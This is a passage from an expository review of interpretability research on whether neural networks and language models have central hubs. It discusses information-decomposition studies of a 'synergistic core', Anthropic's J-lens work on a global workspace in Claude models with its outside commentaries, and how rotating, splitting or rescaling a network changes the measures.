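Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, and α, set to 0.8, gives longer routes less influence. The sum includes only routes short enough to affect the output before the task ends.

They tested the measure on small recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed their activity back to one another at the next time step. The networks had 16 inputs in four groups, and one task was to compute each group's average over five steps. Across four tasks, the part of R that links inputs to outputs had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with the ideal solution, compared with 0.03 to 0.24 for the raw weights between hidden neurons. The raw weights are a poor baseline, because hidden neurons have no natural order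 and their weights need not line up with a map from inputs to outputs even in a perfectly modular network. It is still impressive that R recovers the ideal map from the weights alone, without running the network on any data.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that processing looks distributed when a network uses many parallel routes, and localized when those routes converge on specific nodes. Their experiments do not test this idea, because R measures how much each input influences each output, not how important the nodes in between are. One could look for such nodes by deleting each neuron in turn and computing how much R changes. R also leaves out each neuron's activation function. For transformers, Sharma and colleagues caution that the analyst must first choose carefully what to count as a node and an edge.

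### The hub in every transformer

Whether a transformer looks centralized can depend entirely on whether the residual stream counts as a node. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, or 156 components in total. All of them read from the residual stream and add to it. If the stream is a node, the graph is a star and has a centralization of 1. If the stream is left out, two components can instead be connected whenever the later one can read what the earlier one wrote. Every pair of components is then connected except heads in the same layer, and degree centralization falls to 0.07. A copy of the model with random weights gets the same two scores.

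The hourglass measure has the same problem. If the residual stream is drawn as one node, every component forms a loop with it. Sabrin and Dovrolis's method merges nodes that form loops, so the whole transformer becomes a single node. Giving each layer its own stream node avoids the loops, but every path then crosses every stream node, so any one of them can form the core by itself, whatever the model has learned.

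*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Components can use this channel without sharing information, because each can write to and read from its own directions. In a two-dimensional stream, a head that writes along (1, 0) has no direct effect on one that reads along (0, 1). The 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's stream could therefore act as hundreds of separate channels, even though a diagram of the architecture shows a single hub.

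Virtual weights measure how strongly one component could influence another. They are the product of the weights with which the first component writes and the weights with which the second reads. They can be large even for two components that never interact on real text, so they too are incomplete evidence of what the model does. To find a learned hub, researchers have to study the model's activity and check whether many components use the same few directions. Research on J-space (a set of directions related to the words a model is disposed to produce) is based on the same idea.

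### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

Information theory offers a way to describe activity without a wiring diagram. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two sources and Y is the target they may tell us about. Three simple cases show the kinds of information they can carry:

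| Case | Bits from X₁ alone | Bits from X₂ alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: X₁, X₂ and Y are the same coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Y equals X₁, and X₂ is an unrelated toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to X₁ |
| XOR: Y is 1 if exactly one of two independent tosses is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In the XOR case, either source alone is useless, but together they determine Y. Real sources usually carry a mixture. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information into a redundant part R, two unique parts U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part S:

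I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

The three quantities on the left can be computed from data, but they don't determine the four unknowns. They do determine the difference R − S, called the co-information. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the co-information's sign is ambiguous because it mixes redundancy with synergy. If Y consists of two bits, one a copy and one an XOR, the difference is zero, as it would be with no redundancy or synergy.

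The decomposition therefore needs a further definition. A common choice sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). But suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and Y lists both results. Each source gives one bit, so R = 1, and the equations give U₁ = U₂ = 0 and S = 1. Most people would instead say that each toss provides one bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend the general approach but acknowledge that this formula may not suit variables without a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They add that no single definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

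### The synergistic core

The largest claim about a center based on these measures is in Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families as follows:

1. They gave each model prompts from six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
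2. At every token, they recorded the norm (length) of each attention head's output vector. Each head thus had a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads.
3. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the pair's current values carry about its values at the next token. The information can be redundant, unique to either head or synergistic at each of the two moments, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. They used only the information that was synergistic at both moments and the information that was redundant at both. This extension of the decomposition to time is called integrated information decomposition.
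4. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners and prompts, ranked the heads on each, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

If the least synergistic head has rank 1, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. The average score per layer was highest in the middle of the models and low near the input and output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and the others a redundant periphery. The pattern was absent from the earliest saved versions of Pythia-1B and emerged gradually during training. The model therefore learned this pattern, unlike the star formed by the residual stream.

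The method and the name come from brain research. According to Luppi and colleagues' *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, redundant interactions are mainly associated with sensory and motor processing, and synergistic interactions support complex cognition across higher-order brain networks.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on the core. They removed heads from most to least synergistic, which changed the model's next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order did. In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This reduced accuracy on math problems much more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

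Finally, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained half the attention heads of a small math model while leaving the other half unchanged. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs, and better results than training the most redundant half, by about five times that spread. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. To explain this contrast, they cite earlier findings that supervised training encourages memorization and reinforcement learning encourages generalization, but they did not test that explanation separately. Each condition had only five runs, and they reported the best of several late checkpoints from each, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

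### What the tests leave open

The removal and noise tests show that the heads with high scores matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. Most of these heads are in the middle layers, and the study does not report whether the random heads came from the same layers, so the heads' position could explain the results. Position could also explain the training experiment, since middle layers may be better places to learn math. Comparing heads with high and low scores within one layer would separate the two explanations. The small effect of disturbing the redundant heads supports the synergy explanation. Many of those heads are near the input, where the study notes that some earlier work found layers to contribute more than intermediate ones, so their position alone would not predict a small effect.

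The score ranks heads relative to one another, so even a model with hardly any synergy would have a "most synergistic" quarter, and halving every head's synergy would leave all the scores the same. The contrast between layers is informative, but a high score doesn't show that a head's interactions are mostly synergistic.

Norms also discard the direction of a head's output, which carries much of the information. The vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, −4) all have a norm of 5, although the last is the opposite of the first. A head could therefore reverse its output between two tokens without changing the norm. The measurements capture how strongly heads write to the residual stream, but not what they write. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also note that they left out the MLP blocks.

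Analyzing pairs can miss synergy among larger groups. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of three independent coin tosses come up heads. All three tosses together determine Y, but any two give no information about it, so an analysis of pairs finds no synergy. According to Riedl and Rosas, the number of parts grows so fast as larger groups are included that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. They therefore describe the synergistic core as a result about the density of synergistic pairs.

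It is also not entirely clear which definition of redundancy the ranks are based on. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used Williams and Beer's original definition, which takes the minimum information separately for each value of the target and then averages. Riedl and Rosas say the same study used the smaller of the two total amounts of information. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers, so one of them probably contains a mistake, but the two definitions can give different values.

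Whichever definition Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used, differences in total information can distort their comparisons between heads. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024) shows, for simple Gaussian systems, that the redundant and synergistic parts do not grow in proportion to the total, so dividing by the total does not make systems comparable. It proposes comparing each system with many random systems that carry the same total. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no such correction. Some of the contrast between layers could come from heads in the middle layers carrying more or less total information about their next values than heads in other layers.

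### Redundancy among three heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) measures the information shared by pairs and triples of attention heads in the same layer, based on which tokens each head attended to most in 500 math problems. In the first layers of BERT and GPT-2, and in a small Llama model, every triple computed had a negative value, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy, the opposite of synergy.

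This agrees with the redundant early layers that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found, but the data may not support it. Nearly all the pairs of heads in BERT shared about 6.215 units of information. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the largest value 500 samples can give, and a pair can reach it only if each head's record is different for every problem. The passport numbers and phone numbers of 500 people would also reach this maximum. Every number is unique, so within that sample a passport number identifies its owner's phone number, even though the two are unrelated. The measured redundancy may therefore come from having too few samples for such detailed records.

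Bouchaffra also used a score based on pairs of heads to decide which heads to remove. Removing the 20 percent of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 when heads were removed at random. When he removed fewer than about 12 percent, random removal sometimes did better. The score adds a head's own variability to the information it shares with other heads, so a head that duplicates others gets a high score and is kept. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether redundant heads are dispensable.

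### Synergy without a center

Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not identify a hub, because two heads can carry synergistic information that is not broadcast and that no other component reads. A hub can also create redundancy. In the averaging network, all 1,000 output neurons receive the same ten subtotals and compute the same number, so their outputs are completely redundant.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues offer further evidence for integration. They found that a graph with edges weighted by the synergy between heads had higher global efficiency than one weighted by redundancy. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of one divided by the distance between them. It measures how close nodes are to one another, which is different from centralization. Of the ten pairs in a five-node star, four are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so its efficiency is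 (4 + 6/2)/10 = 0.7. A ring of five has an efficiency of 0.75, and a graph with every possible edge has an efficiency of 1, although both have a centralization of 0. In addition, the edges in the synergy graph are statistical relationships, so a short path between two heads does not mean that a message can travel along it.

The distinction matters because others already use the finding as evidence for larger claims. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites the synergistic core in an assessment of AI consciousness, partly because anesthesia disrupts how the corresponding part of the human brain integrates information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also say that the brain's core includes regions that researchers associate with a global workspace. However, the language-model study did not test whether information in the core becomes available to the rest of the model.

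In their defense of information decomposition, Riedl and Rosas describe synergistic information as "strictly de-localized", because it is not available from any single source. This makes it harder to infer a center from synergy. Synergy among the heads in the middle layers would mean that the information is spread across them jointly. Those layers could still be central in the sense that the rest of the model depends on them, but that needs separate evidence.

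Riedl and Rosas also propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The core study measured information about the heads' own next norms. Riedl and Rosas accept this kind of measurement as a test of whether a system is capable of emergence, but the measurement doesn't connect the synergy to the model's answers.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes that connection for ten attention heads in GPT-2 that help complete sentences with the right name. The experimenters ablated all 1,024 combinations of the heads and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for that name. Three heads had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed substantially in pairs. This is more direct evidence that heads work together, although the number of combinations to test doubles with each added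 head. To show that the heads also form a hub, an experimenter would have to find what they jointly write to the residual stream, change it, and check whether many later components respond.

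## Do language models have a central workspace?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic changed information in the residual stream of several Claude models and tested how this affected the rest of each model. They concluded that the models contain a hub similar to the one that global workspace theory describes in the brain.

### Specialized processors and a shared store

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It is best known as a theory of consciousness, but researchers can test its claim about architecture without taking a position on consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors, for functions such as vision, speech and movement, which work in parallel with little access to one another. A shared store called the workspace holds a small selection of their results at any moment and broadcasts it to all of them. Once the sight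 of a dog enters the workspace, for example, a person can name the dog, plan a way around it or recall being bitten.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarize the version they developed with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with unusually long connections. These neurons are spread throughout the brain but are denser in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the parts of the temporal cortex that do higher-level processing. They amplify and sustain the selected information.

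Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, whom Anthropic invited to comment on its study, reduce global workspace theory to four conditions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026): (1) the system has specialized modules that work in parallel, (2) the modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity, (3) the workspace sends its contents to every module, and (4) what the workspace already holds influences what enters next. The first condition is a strong form of separation, and the other three describe a hub.

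### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from one property of workspace contents, which is that a person can report them. They looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later in the text. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

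J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the last layer and token t′, where t′ is t or later. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the final stream changes per small change in each number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts.

To read an activation h, they apply the model's own final steps to the result:

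lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function is the model's last rescaling, the matrix W_U turns the final stream into one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector. If an activation points strongly along the vector for "spider", then "spider" ranks near the top of the readout.

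The averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.6 in one context and lowers it by 0.6 in another. The average effect is zero, so that direction adds nothing to the lens's vector for "spider". A direction that raises the logit by 0.2 in both contexts has an average effect of 0.2, so it does contribute to the vector.

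One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In the first third, the readouts were mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, which the researchers call the workspace layers, the readouts were concepts related to the task, and after that they were the next token.

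### From lens vectors to J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, and in the workspace layers the J-lens vectors span most of the stream. Combining enough of them could therefore produce almost any activation. To define something smaller than the whole stream, Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each in a positive amount.

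Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the lens vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the limit is one vector. J-space then consists of two rays, one along each axis. The activation (3, 1) is not in J-space. Its J-space component is the nearest point in J-space, (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). If the limit is two vectors, J-space contains (3, 1) and the remainder is zero. The split between J-space and everything else therefore depends on the limit, which Gurnee and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

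### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether J-space affects what a model reports, researchers asked the model, for example, to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the activation's component along "Soccer" with one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence for a workspace, because the lens picks out directions that make the model say a particular word, so swapping them would be expected to change the answer even without a workspace.

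A stricter test used representations of concepts that the researchers had found without the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. After scaling both parts to the same size, they used each to swap one concept for another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space component and 5 percent with the remainder. With the pure J-lens vectors, the figure was 88 percent.

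Unspoken steps in reasoning are better evidence, because the model has to use a concept without saying it. In the question about legs, replacing the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The remainder mattered more for two-step questions than it did for reports. On 90 such questions, swapping the J-space component of a separately measured concept changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the run. Most of the remainder's effect evidently came from later layers that turned it back into J-space content.

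The vector for a hidden step might also contain part of the answer. If the vector for France contained some of the vector for Paris, swapping France for China could change the model's answer without any reasoning in between. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the hidden step with swaps of the answer at different layers. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the step before it computes the answer.

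They also tested whether many operations can use the same vector, which the theory calls global availability. They made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. These results show that several operations can read the same vector, but they fall well short of showing universal access. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so in some cases the lens may not have found the direction that the model uses.

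### Which tasks depend on J-space?

According to the theory, routine processing can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving a model passages in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in its activations over the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

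An experiment with line lengths gave a clearer result. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke each line at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line break in the continuation task. The model can therefore use the same information with or without J-space.

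For a broader test, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They spared the ten tokens the model was most likely to produce next, so that they would not simply block the answer. They then measured performance on fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions; odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
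| Performance well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher; analogies; summaries; trivia questions; two-step reasoning; translation; writing sonnets |
| Much smaller with written steps than without | School math problems, with and without written steps |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The results might instead depend on whether the model has to produce words that are not in the prompt. Most of the tasks it could still do involve choosing among given options or copying from a passage, while most of the tasks it failed require new words. Trivia questions mostly take one step of recall, which the study elsewhere counts as automatic, yet performance on them fell sharply. Sparing the most likely next tokens also does not protect words that the model needs later in a summary or a sonnet. Math with written steps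 is evidence against the word-production explanation, because it requires long answers and performance held up fairly well. The experiments with Spanish passages and line lengths are also more convincing than the table, because they vary the task while keeping the passage the same or similar.

The researchers say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need J-space. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space would then be true by definition, so testing the theory requires an independent way to classify tasks.

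### How much does it hold?

To measure capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically stopped after about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10 percent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and counted how many list words were among the top 25 readouts in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly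 the whole list was present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. When the list changed from animals to colors, the animals disappeared from the readouts within a few words.

J-space's limited capacity does not make it a bottleneck. In the network that averages temperatures, the ten middle neurons are a bottleneck because the readings cannot reach the outputs any other way. In a transformer, information outside J-space reaches the same later layers through the same residual stream, as the line lengths did. The limit also applies to each token separately. Attention can retrieve information from any earlier token, so a model that has read a thousand tokens can draw on a thousand small stores.

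### Amplifiers and broadcast heads

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcasting in the model's weights. They fed vectors of equal length, one at a time, into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random vectors did. Vectors along the output directions of individual neurons in the preceding MLP block produced outputs about the same size as random vectors did.

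Two scores measure how much an attention head amplifies J-lens vectors and whether it preserves their identity, so that the output for "dog" resembles the vector for "dog" more than the vectors for other words. The top 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers, called broadcast heads, did much better on both scores than the best heads for most other kinds of direction. Only heads chosen for directions closely aligned with J-space came close.

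The researchers then removed the broadcast heads and compared the results with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens readouts that remained, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The researchers also tested whether the model could report a concept that they inserted into its activations while it was reading the prompt. The intact model succeeded 54 percent of the time. Removing the broadcast heads lowered this to 9 percent, while removing random heads did not lower it. This is good evidence that the broadcast heads carry J-space content from one token to another. But the model's most likely next token stayed the same at 95 percent of positions when the broadcast heads were removed, so ordinary text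 prediction depends little on them.

### How much follows from the definition?

Butlin and colleagues object that the wide influence of J-lens vectors may come from how the lens finds them. It looks for directions with large effects on later output, so it should find directions to which later components respond strongly. The algebra supports this. Ignoring attention, the next layer changes h to h + MLP(h). If M is the average Jacobian of that MLP block, a token's J-lens vector v is roughly

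v = w + Mᵀw

where w is the same token's J-lens vector one layer later and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The term Mᵀw contains only directions that affect the block's output, so it tilts v toward what the block amplifies.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the residual stream is a vector of 100 numbers, and the MLP block multiplies the first number by 9, adds the result back to that number, and ignores the other 99. Suppose also that a token's logit is the sum of all 100 numbers after this step. Raising the first number by 1 then raises the logit by 10, while raising any other number by 1 raises it by 1, so the token's J-lens vector is (10, 1, 1, …, 1). Scaled to length 1, this vector produces an MLP output of length 6.4, compared with about 0.6 for a typical random direction. The amplification is about ten times greater for the J-lens vector,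 even though this network has nothing like a workspace.

We can't tell from this how much of the amplification in Claude follows from the definition. Some of it probably doesn't, because J-lens vectors in the early layers are defined the same way, yet the next MLP block hardly amplifies them. But those vectors may be too noisy to show the effect.

Comparisons with random directions and neuron outputs do not answer the objection, because nobody chose those directions for their effect on later output. A better control used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that breaks activations into directions called features. Gurnee and colleagues sorted these features by how sharply each one's lens readout peaked on a few tokens. The features with the sharpest peaks were amplified most, and in the early workspace layers they were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors. This partly answers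 the objection, because the autoencoder finds features without using their effect on the output, and the sharpness of a readout does not depend on the overall size of that effect, but the researchers still used the lens to group the features.

Another control for the attention heads rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which changed their directions in the residual stream but kept the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated set scored much lower, so the heads' preference for J-lens vectors does not come from those angles. However, the rotated vectors also no longer have large effects on later output, so this control doesn't show whether the preference comes from how J-lens vectors are defined or from a real workspace.

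A more direct test would replace each token's row of W_U with a random row of the same length and compute J-lens vectors as before. These directions would also have large effects on the final stream, but would have no connection to words. If MLP blocks amplified them tenfold too, the amplification would be little evidence of a workspace for reportable concepts.

The definition explains the swaps in two-step reasoning less easily. A vector that makes the model more likely to output "ant" would not necessarily make it output "6". These swaps, and the swaps of one country across several questions, are the strongest evidence that later components share J-space content.

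### A workspace made of directions

Dehaene and Naccache point out that J-space is a set of directions over ordinary neurons, whereas their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons. The neurons that carry J-space content also carry everything else, so a map of individual neurons would not show a hub, even though a description in terms of directions could. Dehaene and Naccache consider the difference between directions and dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. But it matters for whether the model is called centralized, because the answer may depend on which description is used.

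It also matters to engineers, who could not remove the workspace by deleting a group of neurons without damaging much else. They would have to remove particular directions from the residual stream at many layers, and these directions differ between layers.

The J-lens covers only concepts named by a single token. It shows "prompt injection", for example, as two separate words, without indicating that they belong together. Butlin and colleagues therefore distinguish J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the model's actual workspace. If J-space misses part of W-space, the estimate of the workspace's capacity may be too low. The strong amplification of some autoencoder features also suggests that the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

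### Entry and recurrence

In the brain, information enters the workspace by ignition. According to Dehaene and Naccache, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity suddenly grows and spreads through many connected circuits. A stimulus exactly at the threshold produces the full response on some trials and only a weak one on others. Dehaene and Naccache argued in their first draft that the Anthropic study had not shown ignition, and Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment.

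In one experiment, researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it was close to the activation for one country or the other alone, and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but the same switch appeared in the activation as a whole, only slightly later and less sharply than in J-space. It could therefore be a general property of how the model resolves ambiguity.

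Ignition in the brain is also competitive, since one content keeps others out. Asking the model to keep a concept in mind reduced its performance on mental arithmetic, but only moderately. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that J-space has limited capacity but that it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. The mechanism that controls entry to J-space is also unknown. The line-length experiment shows that a question can bring information into J-space, but it does not identify the components that put it there.

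Recurrence is a larger difference. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for recurrence. First, successive layers can carry out successive steps, as when the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order while Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Second, each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. This loop through the text passes on only one token at a time, although attention can also retrieve earlier activations directly.

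### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory. They find strong evidence for the privileged set but are not convinced that it forms a unified stream, since J-lens vectors useful for arithmetic could in principle work through one mechanism and those useful for creative writing through another.

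The broadcast heads are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages over many vectors, so each head might carry only part of J-space. Another experiment suggests that J-space has different functions at different depths. Dehaene and Naccache describe a task in which the model read passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model then had to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. With the concept's J-lens vector removed from the early workspace layers, the model could still name the concept when told to, but it also named the concept about five times as often when told to name something else. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction.

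The comparison with global workspace theory is weakest on modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside J-space takes place in separate, encapsulated modules, and studies of arithmetic and other tasks have found considerable overlap between functions. Butlin and colleagues note that without modules, it is unclear what "global" broadcast means. The theory holds that every module in the brain receives the workspace's contents. In a language model, researchers can show that many components respond to J-space, but they have no definite list of receivers, so they cannot check whether the broadcast reaches them all.

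### A partial replication

In another of the invited commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that a shared format is a sensible solution for a model that does several steps of reasoning at once. For example, on reading "Michael Jordan", a model looks up "basketball" before it is clear whether that fact will be needed. If every circuit uses the same direction for "basketball", any later circuit can read it. But if only one circuit uses another's result, the two may use a direction that no other circuit uses and that the lens misses.

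Nanda and two colleagues had an advance draft of the study and repeated some of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Asking the model to keep a concept in mind was moderately successful at making the concept appear in the lens. The layers also fell into bands, but there seemed to be two or three overlapping bands, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found one workspace. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible errors by his team or to the weaker model.

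In Nanda's tests of two-step facts on Qwen, swapping the hidden step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that in pairs such as France and Paris one vector already contained much of the other. His results therefore do not confirm that swapping a hidden step works by redirecting Qwen's reasoning.

Nanda is still persuaded, mainly by the experiments on Claude, that language models have some shared space for intermediate results. He offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The experiments he lists do not test capacity or broadcast, so they provide little evidence about whether such a space in Qwen acts as a hub.

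## Does the verdict depend on what counts as a component?

A model may seem to have a hub when an analyst describes it in terms of directions but not when they describe it in terms of neurons, as J-space illustrates. Measures of spread and separation also depend on the description. An engineer can rewrite a network so that it gives the same output for every input but scores very differently on these measures.

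### Three ways to rewrite a network

The most troublesome change is rotation. Suppose one unit carries the signal x_A for function A and another carries the signal x_B for function B. Neither unit has an activation function, so each simply passes on its number. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two numbers with

u = (x_A − x_B)/√2 and v = (x_A + x_B)/√2

The next layer can recover the original signals, since x_A = (v + u)/√2 and x_B = (v − u)/√2. If its weights incorporate these formulas, every output stays the same. But each unit now carries both signals. Setting v to zero leaves (x_A − x_B)/2 in place of x_A and (x_B − x_A)/2 in place of x_B. Removing either unit therefore damages both signals equally, whereas before the rotation it destroyed one and spared the other. So each function's spread rises from one unit to two, and the double dissociation disappears.

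Splitting replaces one neuron with k copies, each with the same incoming weights and 1/k of the outgoing weights, so the next layer receives the same total. In the earlier comparison of indices, network A had contributions of (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a participation ratio of 3.2 out of 8. Splitting its largest neuron into eight copies gives fifteen equal contributions and a ratio of 15 out of 15, the score of a perfectly distributed computation. Splitting can also hide a hub. The network that averages temperatures scored 0.99 on the hourglass measure because all its paths ran through ten middle neurons. If each of those is split into a hundred copies, covering 90 percent of the paths takes 900 neurons, as many as it would take without a middle layer, and the score falls to 0.

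Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. A ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with zero, then has c times its old activation, but its contribution stays the same because its outgoing weights are divided by c. Suppose two neurons contribute equally and both have outgoing weights of length 1. Rescaling one of them by 10 reduces the length of its outgoing weights to 0.1, so the participation ratio based on outgoing weights falls from 2 to 1.2.

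| Measure | Rotation | Splitting | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, based on the size of weights or activations | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Spread, based on ablations or Shapley values | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Selectivity of each neuron | Changes | Same | Same |
| Distances between the layer's activation patterns | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Effect of ablating the whole layer | Same | Same | Same |

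At least some of these changes reflect real differences between the networks. A network with a hundred copies of a neuron is safer against the loss of one of them, and deleting a neuron from the rotated network harms both functions. The scores correctly describe how the neurons implement the computation. They are misleading only when treated as facts about the computation itself, which is the same in both versions.

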